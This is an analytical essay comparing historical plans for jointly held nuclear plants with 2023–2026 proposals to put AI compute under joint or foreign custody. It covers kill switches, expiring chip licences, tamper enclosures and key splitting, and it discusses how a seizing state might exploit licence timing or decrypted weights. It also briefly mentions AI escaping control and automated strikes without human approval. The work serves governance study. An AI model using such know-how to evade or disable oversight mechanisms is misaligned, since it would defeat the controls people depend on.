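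### The 2005 analysis of takeover by the host

The expert group called a host's takeover of a jointly held plant "breakout". In its scenario, the host creates a political emergency, expels the foreign staff and withdraws from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets members leave on three months' notice. The host's safeguards agreement then ends, and the host runs the plant without international control.

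The group thought a joint plant protected better against this than a national one, provided that foreigners worked there and the partners' activities were closely intertwined. A takeover would alienate the partners, might provoke retaliation and would give other governments notice, "hopefully within the 3 months necessary to do something about it". The 1946 board wanted this kind of warning. The group asked the Security Council to be prepared to respond, but did not otherwise explain what governments should do in those three months. They would have little time to act if an established plant needs only a few months to make a bomb's worth of uranium.

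It also suggested that hosts could give up their right to leave the NPT, accept safeguards that continued after withdrawal, or promise to return equipment and material. These promises would make a violation harder to excuse, but a government that has just expelled its partners is unlikely to return the centrifuges.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, after the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Two years later, the expert group recorded that the Security Council had taken no action on the announcement. North Korea had no jointly owned plant, so there were no partners to react. Still, the episode counts against assuming that a clear warning produces a quick response.

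The group also worried that a host might take over the plant and stay in the NPT, which permits national enrichment for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would remain, and the government could say it had merely ended a business partnership. The 1946 plan would have ruled out this excuse by banning national plants. The group saw no prospect of a similar worldwide rule soon, since states without nuclear weapons would probably demand further disarmament in exchange. It recommended voluntary arrangements instead.

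Unlike the 1946 plan, the group wanted fewer and larger plants, because inspectors could watch them more closely and thieves would have fewer targets. This makes sense for detecting theft and secret diversion, but it works against a strategic balance of sites. The group discussed whether hosts should already possess the technology and whether a site should have extraterritorial status. It did not propose distributing plants so that if one state seized those on its territory, its rivals could do the same.

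Later critics wanted stronger legal control over the sites. NRDC, an American environmental organisation, argued that existing safeguards would not significantly hinder a host state that had left the NPT and wanted to use its enrichment plant for weapons. Paine and Cochran proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Association to take over enrichment sites, with the land under international lease. The lease would deny the host any claim of title to the land but would not physically prevent its army from entering.

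### A jointly owned plant in Iran

Iran offered a harder test than Urenco's members because many governments suspected that it wanted a bomb. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006), by a retired British diplomat and an American physicist, nevertheless proposed that Iran and Western governments jointly own and operate an enrichment plant on Iranian soil. Iran would promise not to enrich anywhere else and accept extra inspections to confirm this. Western technicians would work in the plant around the clock, Western accountants would monitor the business, and Western managers would take part in every operating decision.

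Lewis (2006) set out further terms in *Best Option in a Bad Situation*. Iran would lease its existing enrichment equipment to the partnership, which would also lease centrifuges from Urenco and install them in batches. The first batch would arrive within months and the last after seven years or more, bringing the total to perhaps 50,000. Until the first batch was working, the partnership would use Iran's own P1 centrifuges, a type derived from designs Khan stole. Thomson and Forden estimated that the P1s could not make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in that time.

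The proposal contained several protections against expropriation:

- Iran would not own the Urenco machines.
- The sensitive parts would be in sealed "black boxes", which Thomson expected Iranian engineers to find hard to copy.
- International staff on site would make both secret diversion and a takeover more difficult.
- Delivery in batches would keep the plant small at first and give Iran something to lose by seizing it early.

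The foreign staff are the most convincing protection, at least against secret misuse of the plant. The black boxes would make it harder for Iran to build a second plant, but Iran could run the centrifuges without knowing how they were made. If it seized the plant, it would need to rearrange and maintain them, which might be difficult without Urenco's help, though Iran already had centrifuge engineers. (Whether outsiders could disable seized equipment is also a central question for AI chips.) The prospect of future deliveries would give Iran less reason to comply after each batch and none after the last, when the plant would be most valuable.

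The plan's main weakness was that it would have replaced a small, unreliable Iranian plant with a large modern one. Western governments would have known more about what Iran was doing while the partnership lasted, but if it ended, Iran would have needed less time to enrich uranium for a weapon. Iran's neighbours in the Gulf had no enrichment plants of their own, so they could not have matched Iran if it seized the plant. Lewis thought such joint plants were promising but doubted that Iran would accept the deal. The plan was never put into practice.

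The idea returned in 2015, as Iran and six powers were finishing an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. *After the Deal* (Princeton University, 2015) summarises a proposal by Princeton researchers to turn Iran's national enrichment plant into a multinational one before key restrictions began to expire about ten years later. This would have added foreign owners to a plant that Iran already knew how to run.

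### The enrichment consortium since 2025

Iran itself revived the idea on 11 May 2025, during talks with the United States in Oman. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, Iran's foreign minister proposed a regional consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement.

At the end of May the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written offer that also included a consortium, monitored by the IAEA and the United States. *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (Axios, 2025) reported that Washington wanted the enrichment plants outside Iran. Three days later an Iranian official said that Iran could accept a consortium if it operated on Iranian territory (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing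 some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) described a possible compromise in which Iran could continue enriching at low levels while its partners arranged new reactors and joint plants, but would have to stop once it began to receive the benefits.

Both governments could therefore endorse the same word while wanting different things. A plant abroad would have left Iran in the position it had held in Eurodif, while with a plant in Iran, the United States would have had to rely on foreign staff and warning time against a government with trained centrifuge engineers.

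Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the two sides had settled the question. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped the country's enrichment. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the bombing, which left unresolved what would happen to the material. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA called access to it "long overdue".

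American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), Oman's foreign minister saw substantial progress and the parties planned technical talks for 2 March. But American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February.

By November 2026 the United States and Iran were negotiating through mediators. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported on 5 November that Iran was studying "concrete proposals", which officials would not describe. Five days later Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report of a Qatari and Pakistani plan to limit enrichment in Iran to 3.67 per cent. The Sputnik report is second-hand and comes from a Russian state outlet, and a limit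 on enrichment would not by itself create joint ownership.

The material already in Iran proved at least as difficult as the plants. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that he had repeated that position. The talks had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), and the Arms Control Association published *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) in December. Nobody has built the consortium or agreed on its location.

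### Zaporizhzhia, a capture that everyone saw

The Zaporizhzhia power station in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Russian troops attacked it on the night of 3 March 2022 and controlled it by morning. Few seizures could be detected more clearly or quickly, since people around the world watched some of the fighting on the plant's own video feed and Ukraine informed the IAEA within hours.

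Other governments imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine because of the invasion as a whole, but none sent forces to recover the plant. IAEA experts did not reach it until 1 September, and some have remained there in rotation. In October President Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 99 votes to 9 with 60 abstentions. Russia still held the plant in late 2025, when an American peace plan proposed restarting it under IAEA supervision and dividing the electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine.

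At Zaporizhzhia, the Russians kept Ukrainian staff at work under military control because they needed people who knew the reactors. A host that seized an international plant might do the same with foreign technicians. The IAEA also lost remote data from its monitoring equipment at the plant for periods in 2022. Some inspection and monitoring can continue after a plant is captured, but this does not give the owner back any control.

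The reactors may even have protected the force that seized them. Shelling the power station could have released radiation over Ukraine's own people, so Ukraine had strong reasons not to fight a major battle there. American advisers in 1946 imagined an air attack on a seized plant, which is more plausible against an enrichment plant than against a reactor full of used fuel.

Zaporizhzhia is an imperfect test in other respects. Ukraine owned the plant and Russia invaded, so no host turned against its international partners. Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not need the plutonium in the used fuel, so other governments never faced a deadline by which the captor might become a nuclear power. Such a deadline might have made them act more forcefully, or made them more afraid to act if they thought the first bomb was nearly finished.

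### What no host has tried

No government has expelled an international staff from a jointly held enrichment or plutonium plant to make weapons. This is encouraging, but it may reflect which states chose to take part more than the effect of joint ownership. The hosts were mostly allies with little reason to seize a plant. Britain and France already had bombs, and West Germany and the Netherlands would have put their American protection at risk by seizing one.

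No one has tested whether matching plants deter a takeover. Urenco's three host countries have similar plants, but they did not arrange them as a defence against one another. Where there was real suspicion, as between Iran and its neighbours, only one side had plants. The 1946 board designed the balance for the United States and the Soviet Union, which never shared an enrichment plant.

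## Which proposals would put AI compute under joint or foreign custody?

Since 2023, several researchers have worked on a problem much like the 1946 board's, with data centres in place of uranium plants.

Most of the proposals respond to concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. AGI could also do AI research. If each generation of systems quickly built a better one, this "intelligence explosion" would end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. A government that controlled most of the compute at that point might gain a lead its rivals could never close. The proposals differ mainly in where they would put the compute, and so in who could seize it and who would have to respond.

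| Proposal | Where the compute would stand | Owner and operator | Who could stop it | Main danger it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | An international project, using private companies | Leaders of all the founding states | The United States takes over the project |
| Plan A, 2026 | American centres in Mongolia, Chinese centres in Canada | American and Chinese companies | The rival government | Either power breaks the deal |
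| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, 2026 | A few remote sites | An international organisation | The organisation, or about 30 per cent of its members | A host, or the organisation itself, abuses its control |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Monitored sites in each country | The existing owners | The national government, under inspection | Anyone develops superintelligence |

### Intelsat for AGI

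William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, based his proposal on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan and a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China would then be more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

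Private companies would develop the AI under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models.

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that had agreed not to train leading models themselves. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would receive profits but no votes. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

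With nine founders, the American government would need the support of five others. But it could reach the required two-thirds of the votes alone. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 out of 78, exactly two-thirds. The only remaining constraint would then be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty omits.

MacAskill gives two reasons for putting half the compute in the United States. It would make the project more attractive to Washington, and electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries. The 1946 board would have chosen the country on strategic grounds and considered economics only when choosing the site within it. If the other eight founders divided their half equally, each would have about 6 per cent. If training time depended only on the amount of compute, a training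 run that took the whole project one month would take the United States two months alone, and any other founder 16 months. This distribution would discourage Canada or Japan from seizing the data centres on its soil, but it would do little to discourage the United States.

MacAskill therefore relies on two other safeguards in case the American government takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, key splitting would also keep the model weights unreadable until two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them.

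The proposal does not settle whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one could, a seizure would probably meet a quick response, but any of nine governments could also shut down the project over an unrelated quarrel. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so each year, the annual chance that at least one would is about 17 per cent. If the founders had to vote, the United States might be able to protect itself. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement, so a state with 52 per cent can block them. Baruch had tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946, when five states held it. A rule that any three founders could act together would avoid both problems, though MacAskill does not propose one.

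American leaders would have access to the switches too, so they could respond to a shutdown by stopping the data centres abroad, which would leave the project with no working compute anywhere. Under the 1946 plan, by contrast, if countries had responded to one seizure by seizing the plants on their own soil, each host would have had a running plant.

The switches would also cover only the project's own data centres. Members would promise to get the project's approval before training a model elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, but their companies could keep data centres for other work. An American government that lost the use of the project's chips could requisition commercial ones. The Atomic Development Authority would have avoided this problem by owning every dangerous plant.

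The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had suggested a looser arrangement in 2023, a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work on defences against dangerous AI. He wanted more than one laboratory so that a government that captured one, or a laboratory that lost control of its system, would still face the others. His proposal is closer to the 1946 principle than Intelsat for AGI, because no member would need to begin with half of the compute. But it was only an outline, and the network would not by itself stop a large country from building more compute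 outside it.

### Plan A and the rival's data centres next door

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which sets out a plan to move compute out of the rival powers. *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is written as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

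The deal proposed in Plan A would begin with an inventory of chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, partly through manufacturers' customer records. Each would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. Plan A estimates that the governments would trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan. It also estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

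A similar figure, about 99 per cent, appears in Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, but it is the share of AI compute in data centres large enough for governments to declare and monitor. Both figures are the planners' own estimates.

According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan would have the United States put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China put its own in Canada, which borders the United States. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same in Canada. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

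Plan A would move data centres to Mongolia. The planners hope that China could destroy them there without killing anyone or starting a world war, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An attack on data centres in Texas would be an attack on the United States itself. The plan depends on exposed data centres that a rival can easily destroy, whereas the strategic balance of 1946 depended on working plants that a state could take over.

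Accounts of the plan differ over how much compute would be at risk. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it collapsed, while Forethought's description covers nearly all data centres. In Forethought's notes, however, each country would keep enough chips in "cold storage", beyond the rival's reach, to match the compute it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would therefore leave both countries with roughly the compute they started with, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

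The planners want a way to reverse the growth in compute because Plan A would let it continue while holding down software progress from about 2030. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would multiply by about 100 by the start of 2033, and by about 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033 with all the data centres intact, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth might take about two weeks.

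Plan A differs from international custody because American companies would still own and run the American data centres. An American violation might begin with a forbidden training run in a building where training is legal, and Chinese auditors would have to recognise it. No soldiers would have to expel a foreign staff first, because the staff would already be American. The 1946 board had tried to avoid this problem by making the whole operation illegal for a state. Plan A does not avoid it, and relies instead on the auditors, their monitoring equipment and a much stronger response if they find a violation.

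Mongolia would gain little by seizing the data centres. It would need "continue" messages from China to run the American chips, and China and the United States would presumably both object.

### Whether a rival would destroy the compute

Forethought sees three difficulties in carrying out the threat to destroy the data centres. The victim must detect a violation quickly, because an intelligence explosion could be over in days. It must also destroy the data centres before the violator copies out the model weights and before the violator flies in troops to defend the site. Forethought suggests banning the United States and other countries from keeping any forces near their own data centres.

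The third difficulty, which worries Forethought most, is that the victim might choose not to act. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the compute and expect to lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and race. Destroying the compute would immediately hurt Chinese citizens and companies. It might also fail to restore the balance, since the Americans might already have copied out the model and their new methods.

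China would also lose ground in compute. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent, but their stored chips would be split 80 to 8. After mutual destruction, China would go from a little over half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. Fred Iklé complained that restorative measures leave a cheater no worse off than its rivals. Under Plan A, a failed American violation could leave the United States with a larger lead over China than before, though at a huge economic cost.

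China might still prefer destruction if it thought an American intelligence explosion would end with AI escaping everyone's control. Forethought concludes that Plan A is stable only while leaders in both countries remain convinced of that danger. To keep the violator from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might make up most of the violator's economy. As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' compute before anyone corrected it.

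The arrangement becomes harder to enforce with a third power. If Europe caught up with the leaders, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European project without China's help, and Europe and China might break the deal together. The 1946 plan had the same problem with alliances.

Plan A also has few rules for disputes that fall short of destruction. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, cites a scene in which American regulators want to ban a new training method and their Chinese counterparts do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. It adds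 that a country less dependent on AI could start the mutual destruction for economic advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure.

The objection has some force because the two powers would probably disagree often, and mutual destruction is far too large a response to most disagreements. Intelsat for AGI has voting rules for ordinary decisions, but they work mainly because one country has most of the votes. The United States and China could not use the same rules without deciding which of them would have the majority.

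Forethought proposes lowering the stakes in a different way, by stopping the building of chips and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, there would be much less compute to race with. The 1946 board wanted to keep stocks of fissile material small for a similar reason. Forethought admits that software improvements leak more easily to secret projects than hardware does, and that extra compute may allow safer kinds of AI. It leans towards starting with software because governments could add compute later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

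### Deterrence without shared ownership

The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes the threat to destroy compute as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend its main argument. They argue that no superpower would accept a rival turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival.

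Under MAIM, states would keep their own data centres. They would spy on one another's projects and respond to a dangerous one in steps, beginning with cyberattacks or interference with chip supplies. The last steps could include missile strikes on a data centre and its power station. A government that expected other states to stop its project would have less reason to start it. In a more organised version of MAIM, states would agree to leave important facilities vulnerable, and might install off-switches that several of them controlled.

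MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, but the threatened response is to disable a project rather than to kill people. A state relying on it must also act before its rival's project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, cites an earlier version of the threat. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. MIRI points out that such a policy assumes outsiders can recognise a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence. Placing data centres in Mongolia and Canada would make them easier to interrupt but would not help outsiders recognise when to act.

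### One organisation, a few sites and many off-switches

Another group of proposals would replace the competing projects with a single one. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This would end the race between legal projects. It would also make the consortium's compute far more valuable to a state that seized it, since no other government would have a comparable legal project.

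The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026 starts from a similar single institution and adds ways to attack it. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's leading compute into a few facilities and develop AI there. Countries would use the resulting models for approved purposes. They might later regain control of more compute for running AI, under quotas based on population and need as well as present wealth.

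If a country broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute in general. Members would also have their own off-switches to stop the organisation. About 30 per cent of them acting together could shut down the compute, though the threshold might be higher. As a last resort, a country with suitable weapons could bomb a facility on its own judgement. The organisation would build the sites in remote places so that an attack would harm few people.

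The 30 per cent threshold tries to solve the problem MacAskill leaves open. No government could shut everything down alone, and even a powerful one could not veto a shutdown. But a minority can use the rule only if it reaches the threshold. The United Nations commission of 1946 had twelve members, so the rule would have required four, and the Soviet side had only two, the Soviet Union and Poland. The Western majority could have stopped a project at any time, while the Soviet side would have had to rely on bombing.

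The power to bomb the shared sites could also be misused. A government that had secretly kept a stock of chips could destroy the sites and immediately become the leading AI power. It would know exactly where the sites were, and it would have already agreed that bombing them might be legitimate.

The early years could be the most dangerous. The organisation would begin with the large training centres that already exist and merge them over time. If Plan A's estimate that the United States holds 80 per cent of compute before any deal is roughly right, much of the compute the organisation first managed would probably be in the United States, not in the remote places where a strike might be tolerable. Other members would have to trust the off-switches until the remote sites were ready. The 1946 plan had a similar gap, because it left the safer distribution of plants until last.

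The strategy takes the European Coal and Steel Community as a model for fast decisions, with a strong executive and some checks by governments. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the member governments refused the High Authority's request for emergency powers in 1959. The Community also never had to take a factory from a member state by force.

### The draft treaty as a contrast

Scher and colleagues would also gather chips into declared sites, but to prevent superintelligence until someone can develop it safely, so there would be no international project to build it. Each country would keep its chips on its own territory, and inspectors would check how the chips were used.

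This avoids several of the hardest problems in the other proposals. Nobody would have to agree on how to divide votes or persuade a government to let foreigners manage its data centres, an arrangement Gromyko found offensive in the atomic case. Inspectors would also have fewer buildings to watch than if the chips stayed scattered. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the limits would be costly for industry.

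But a government that wanted to leave the treaty would have no foreign owner to expel, so it could send the inspectors home and keep all its compute. Its rivals would still have their own chips and could respond roughly in kind, but the shares would be whatever the countries had when the treaty began. A country with ten times as much compute as its rival would keep that advantage. The treaty deals with this mainly by limiting what everyone may do with the chips, to keep legal data centres as far as possible from producing superintelligence.

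### What spreading and concentrating gain and lose

Suppose each host country has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the compute on its soil in a given year. If all the compute is in one country, there is a 1 per cent chance that a state takes everything. If five countries hold equal shares and act independently, the chance of at least one seizure rises to almost 5 per cent, but the state responsible would have only a fifth of the compute. The other four hosts would together have four times as much.

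The average loss is 1 per cent of the total each year, whether one host holds all the compute or it is spread across five. Spreading it makes seizures more frequent but smaller. If the main fear is that one government will gain an unbeatable lead, spreading is better, provided that the other hosts can use what they have left.

This calculation works for chips but not for model weights. A data centre usually needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so spreading the chips over five sites could create five places where someone might steal the whole model. Intelsat for AGI proposes dividing the key as well to get around this. Its nine founding governments would still involve more staff and more networks, and give spies more chances, than one well-guarded site.

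A small number of sites is also easier to inspect and secure. Scott Alexander's description of Plan A includes searches of everyone who enters or leaves, and network connections so slow that copying the model weights out would take decades. Inspectors could maintain these precautions more thoroughly at three sites than at thirty. The IAEA's expert group made a similar argument in 2005 for fewer, larger nuclear plants.

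The argument for concentration depends on outsiders being unable to do much with the remaining chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and that even this run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. These figures suggest that scattered machines are not yet a serious alternative. They may become one, since the Multi-Sovereign strategy itself assumes that better software could let the same hardware do about ten times as much each year. The organisation would then have to take over smaller and smaller data centres to keep its monopoly.

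The choice of sites also depends on how governments intend to respond to a seizure. Those that intend to carry on with their own compute need many sites that can survive an attack, while those that intend to destroy the seized compute need a few exposed sites that cannot be defended. Intelsat for AGI leans towards many survivable sites, while Plan A and the Multi-Sovereign strategy choose exposed ones. A system could include both kinds, but a violator might also be able to keep each additional site that can survive an attack.

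If the off-switches do not work, a government that seized the chips on its territory would get a fifth of them under the approach with five equal hosts, and the others could keep working. The host of a single site would get all the chips, and the other members could only bomb the site or accept the result.

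## Can a seized data centre be made useless to the state that takes it?

In 1946 nobody could have switched off a uranium plant from another country. If soldiers had seized one of the Atomic Development Authority's plants, the Authority could have relied only on earlier precautions, such as keeping stocks small or denatured. Engineers could, however, design AI chips to work only with permission from outside. Intelsat for AGI depends heavily on this, since its plan would put half of the project's compute in one country.

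Kill switches, expiring licences and on-site destruction are meant to stop a government that seizes a data centre from using its chips, and encryption under a split key is meant to stop it from using the model. The government would still have the building, the cooling and the power supply, which it could use if it had other chips to install.

### Stopping the chips

The simplest kill switch is a remote shutdown. An authorised person signs a stop order with a secret cryptographic key and sends it to the data centre, where the machines check the signature and halt. This can take seconds. But a government that holds the building also controls its network connections and can block the order.

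An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chips stop unless they receive permission to continue. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a detailed design by the researcher Petrie, which works roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it out with a request for a licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits. Since the number is new each time, an old licence does not work again.
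4. The licence gives the chip an allowance of computation, which shrinks as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the lock blocks a piece of essential circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of separate locks on each chip, so that defeating one would leave the rest working. Each lock would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be barely enough, because protecting a lock against attack also takes up space.

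Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A seized centre with 100,000 such chips would still have the computing power of about 1,000 unrestricted ones.

A licence requirement would also stop the chips if governments could not agree on how to respond to a seizure, whereas a system that relied on a stop order would leave them running. This is a considerable advantage, given how slowly governments have responded to violations of nuclear agreements. The "continue" messages in Plan A work on the same principle.

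A state that seized the centre could still use whatever allowance remained. A government that planned ahead would seize it just after a renewal, which could give it about a month of computing under monthly licences or about a day under daily ones.

On-site destruction is meant to stop anyone from removing the lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a design that puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In a version that Ansari describes, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

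The enclosure reacts only when someone interferes with the hardware, so soldiers could walk into the building without triggering it. It therefore works best together with a licence. The licence leaves the seized chip idle, and the enclosure makes it risky to open the chip to get it working again.

Designers could also let outsiders destroy the chips by remote command, but once chips worth billions of dollars were destroyed, the host would have less reason to withdraw. With the chips intact, an international agency could issue new licences and resume work if the soldiers left after a week of negotiations.

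### Splitting the key to the model

A data centre that has been shut down may still hold valuable model weights. Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, a very large secret number. A government that held the whole key could unlock the model alone. Key splitting prevents this by dividing the key among several holders, usually with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

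Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Someone chooses a random slope, here 4, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The key is the line's value at x = 0, and each government receives the value at a different nonzero x.

| Government | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
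| First | f(1) = 11 | 0 |
| Second | f(2) = 15 | 4 |
| Third | f(3) = 19 | 8 |

If the first and second governments combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 4 per step. Going back one step from the first point gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third governments find a rise of 8 over two steps, which is also 4 per step, so they recover 7 too, as would the second and third.

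One share reveals nothing about the secret. The second government knows that the line has the value 4 at x = 2, but not its slope. A slope of 2 would make the secret 0, a slope of 7 would make it 1, and a slope of 4 would make it 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all eleven remain equally likely. Real keys have vastly more possible values, but the same reasoning applies, and no amount of computing power can make up for a missing share.

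Two points determine a line, and six points determine a curve with five random coefficients instead of one. Nine members could therefore each hold one point on such a curve, and any six of them could recover the key. Forethought proposes this two-thirds rule for the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, "if technically feasible". Five members would learn nothing about the key from their points, so any four could block the others by refusing to take part.

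Under the proposed membership, the United States and the other four English-speaking founders would have five shares between them, one too few to unlock the model. The four founders chosen for their role in the chip industry could block unlocking, but only if all four refused. If the American government seized the data centres on its territory, it would need the help of five other founders to read a locked model, while the other eight could unlock their own copy without American help.

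Raising the threshold makes theft harder and obstruction easier. With nine holders, the number needed to unlock the model and the number needed to block it always add up to ten. If eight had to agree, any two could block, and losing two shares would make the model permanently unreadable. Under the six-of-nine rule, the founders could lose three shares and still unlock the model.

Encrypting the weights and splitting the key protect a model much less once it is in use. Chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so they have to decrypt them somewhere while the model runs. Training needs a readable copy throughout because it constantly changes the weights. A state that seizes a running data centre therefore gets the machines on which the model is readable, whereas a stored file alone may be useless to it. The computer that combines the shares of the key also briefly holds the whole key,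 and key splitting cannot recover copies made before the seizure.

Chips like the H100 can partly protect a running model. They have secure areas that shield data even from software run by the machine's owner, so a cloud customer does not have to trust the cloud company. But according to RAND researchers cited by Ansari, these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

### How close the devices are to use

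Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026. Some related devices are already in commercial use, but the versions that custody would require are mostly still designs.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Nearest thing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a customer's access to cloud computing | Deployable now | Cloud companies do this routinely |
| Remote checks on a chip's software and permissions | Near-term for commercial security | Security features on the H100 |
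| Off-switches and expiring licences in the chip | Needs research and development | Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features for paying customers |
| Sealed enclosures that can disable a chip | Needs research and development | No version for AI chips |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

"Needs research and development" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The form of joint approval rated speculative would require several governments to sign before a training run could start. This is more ambitious than splitting the key to a stored file, which needs no new kind of chip. Designers have not settled how to choose the governments, how to manage their keys, how much delay the signatures would cause or what to do if a government does not respond.

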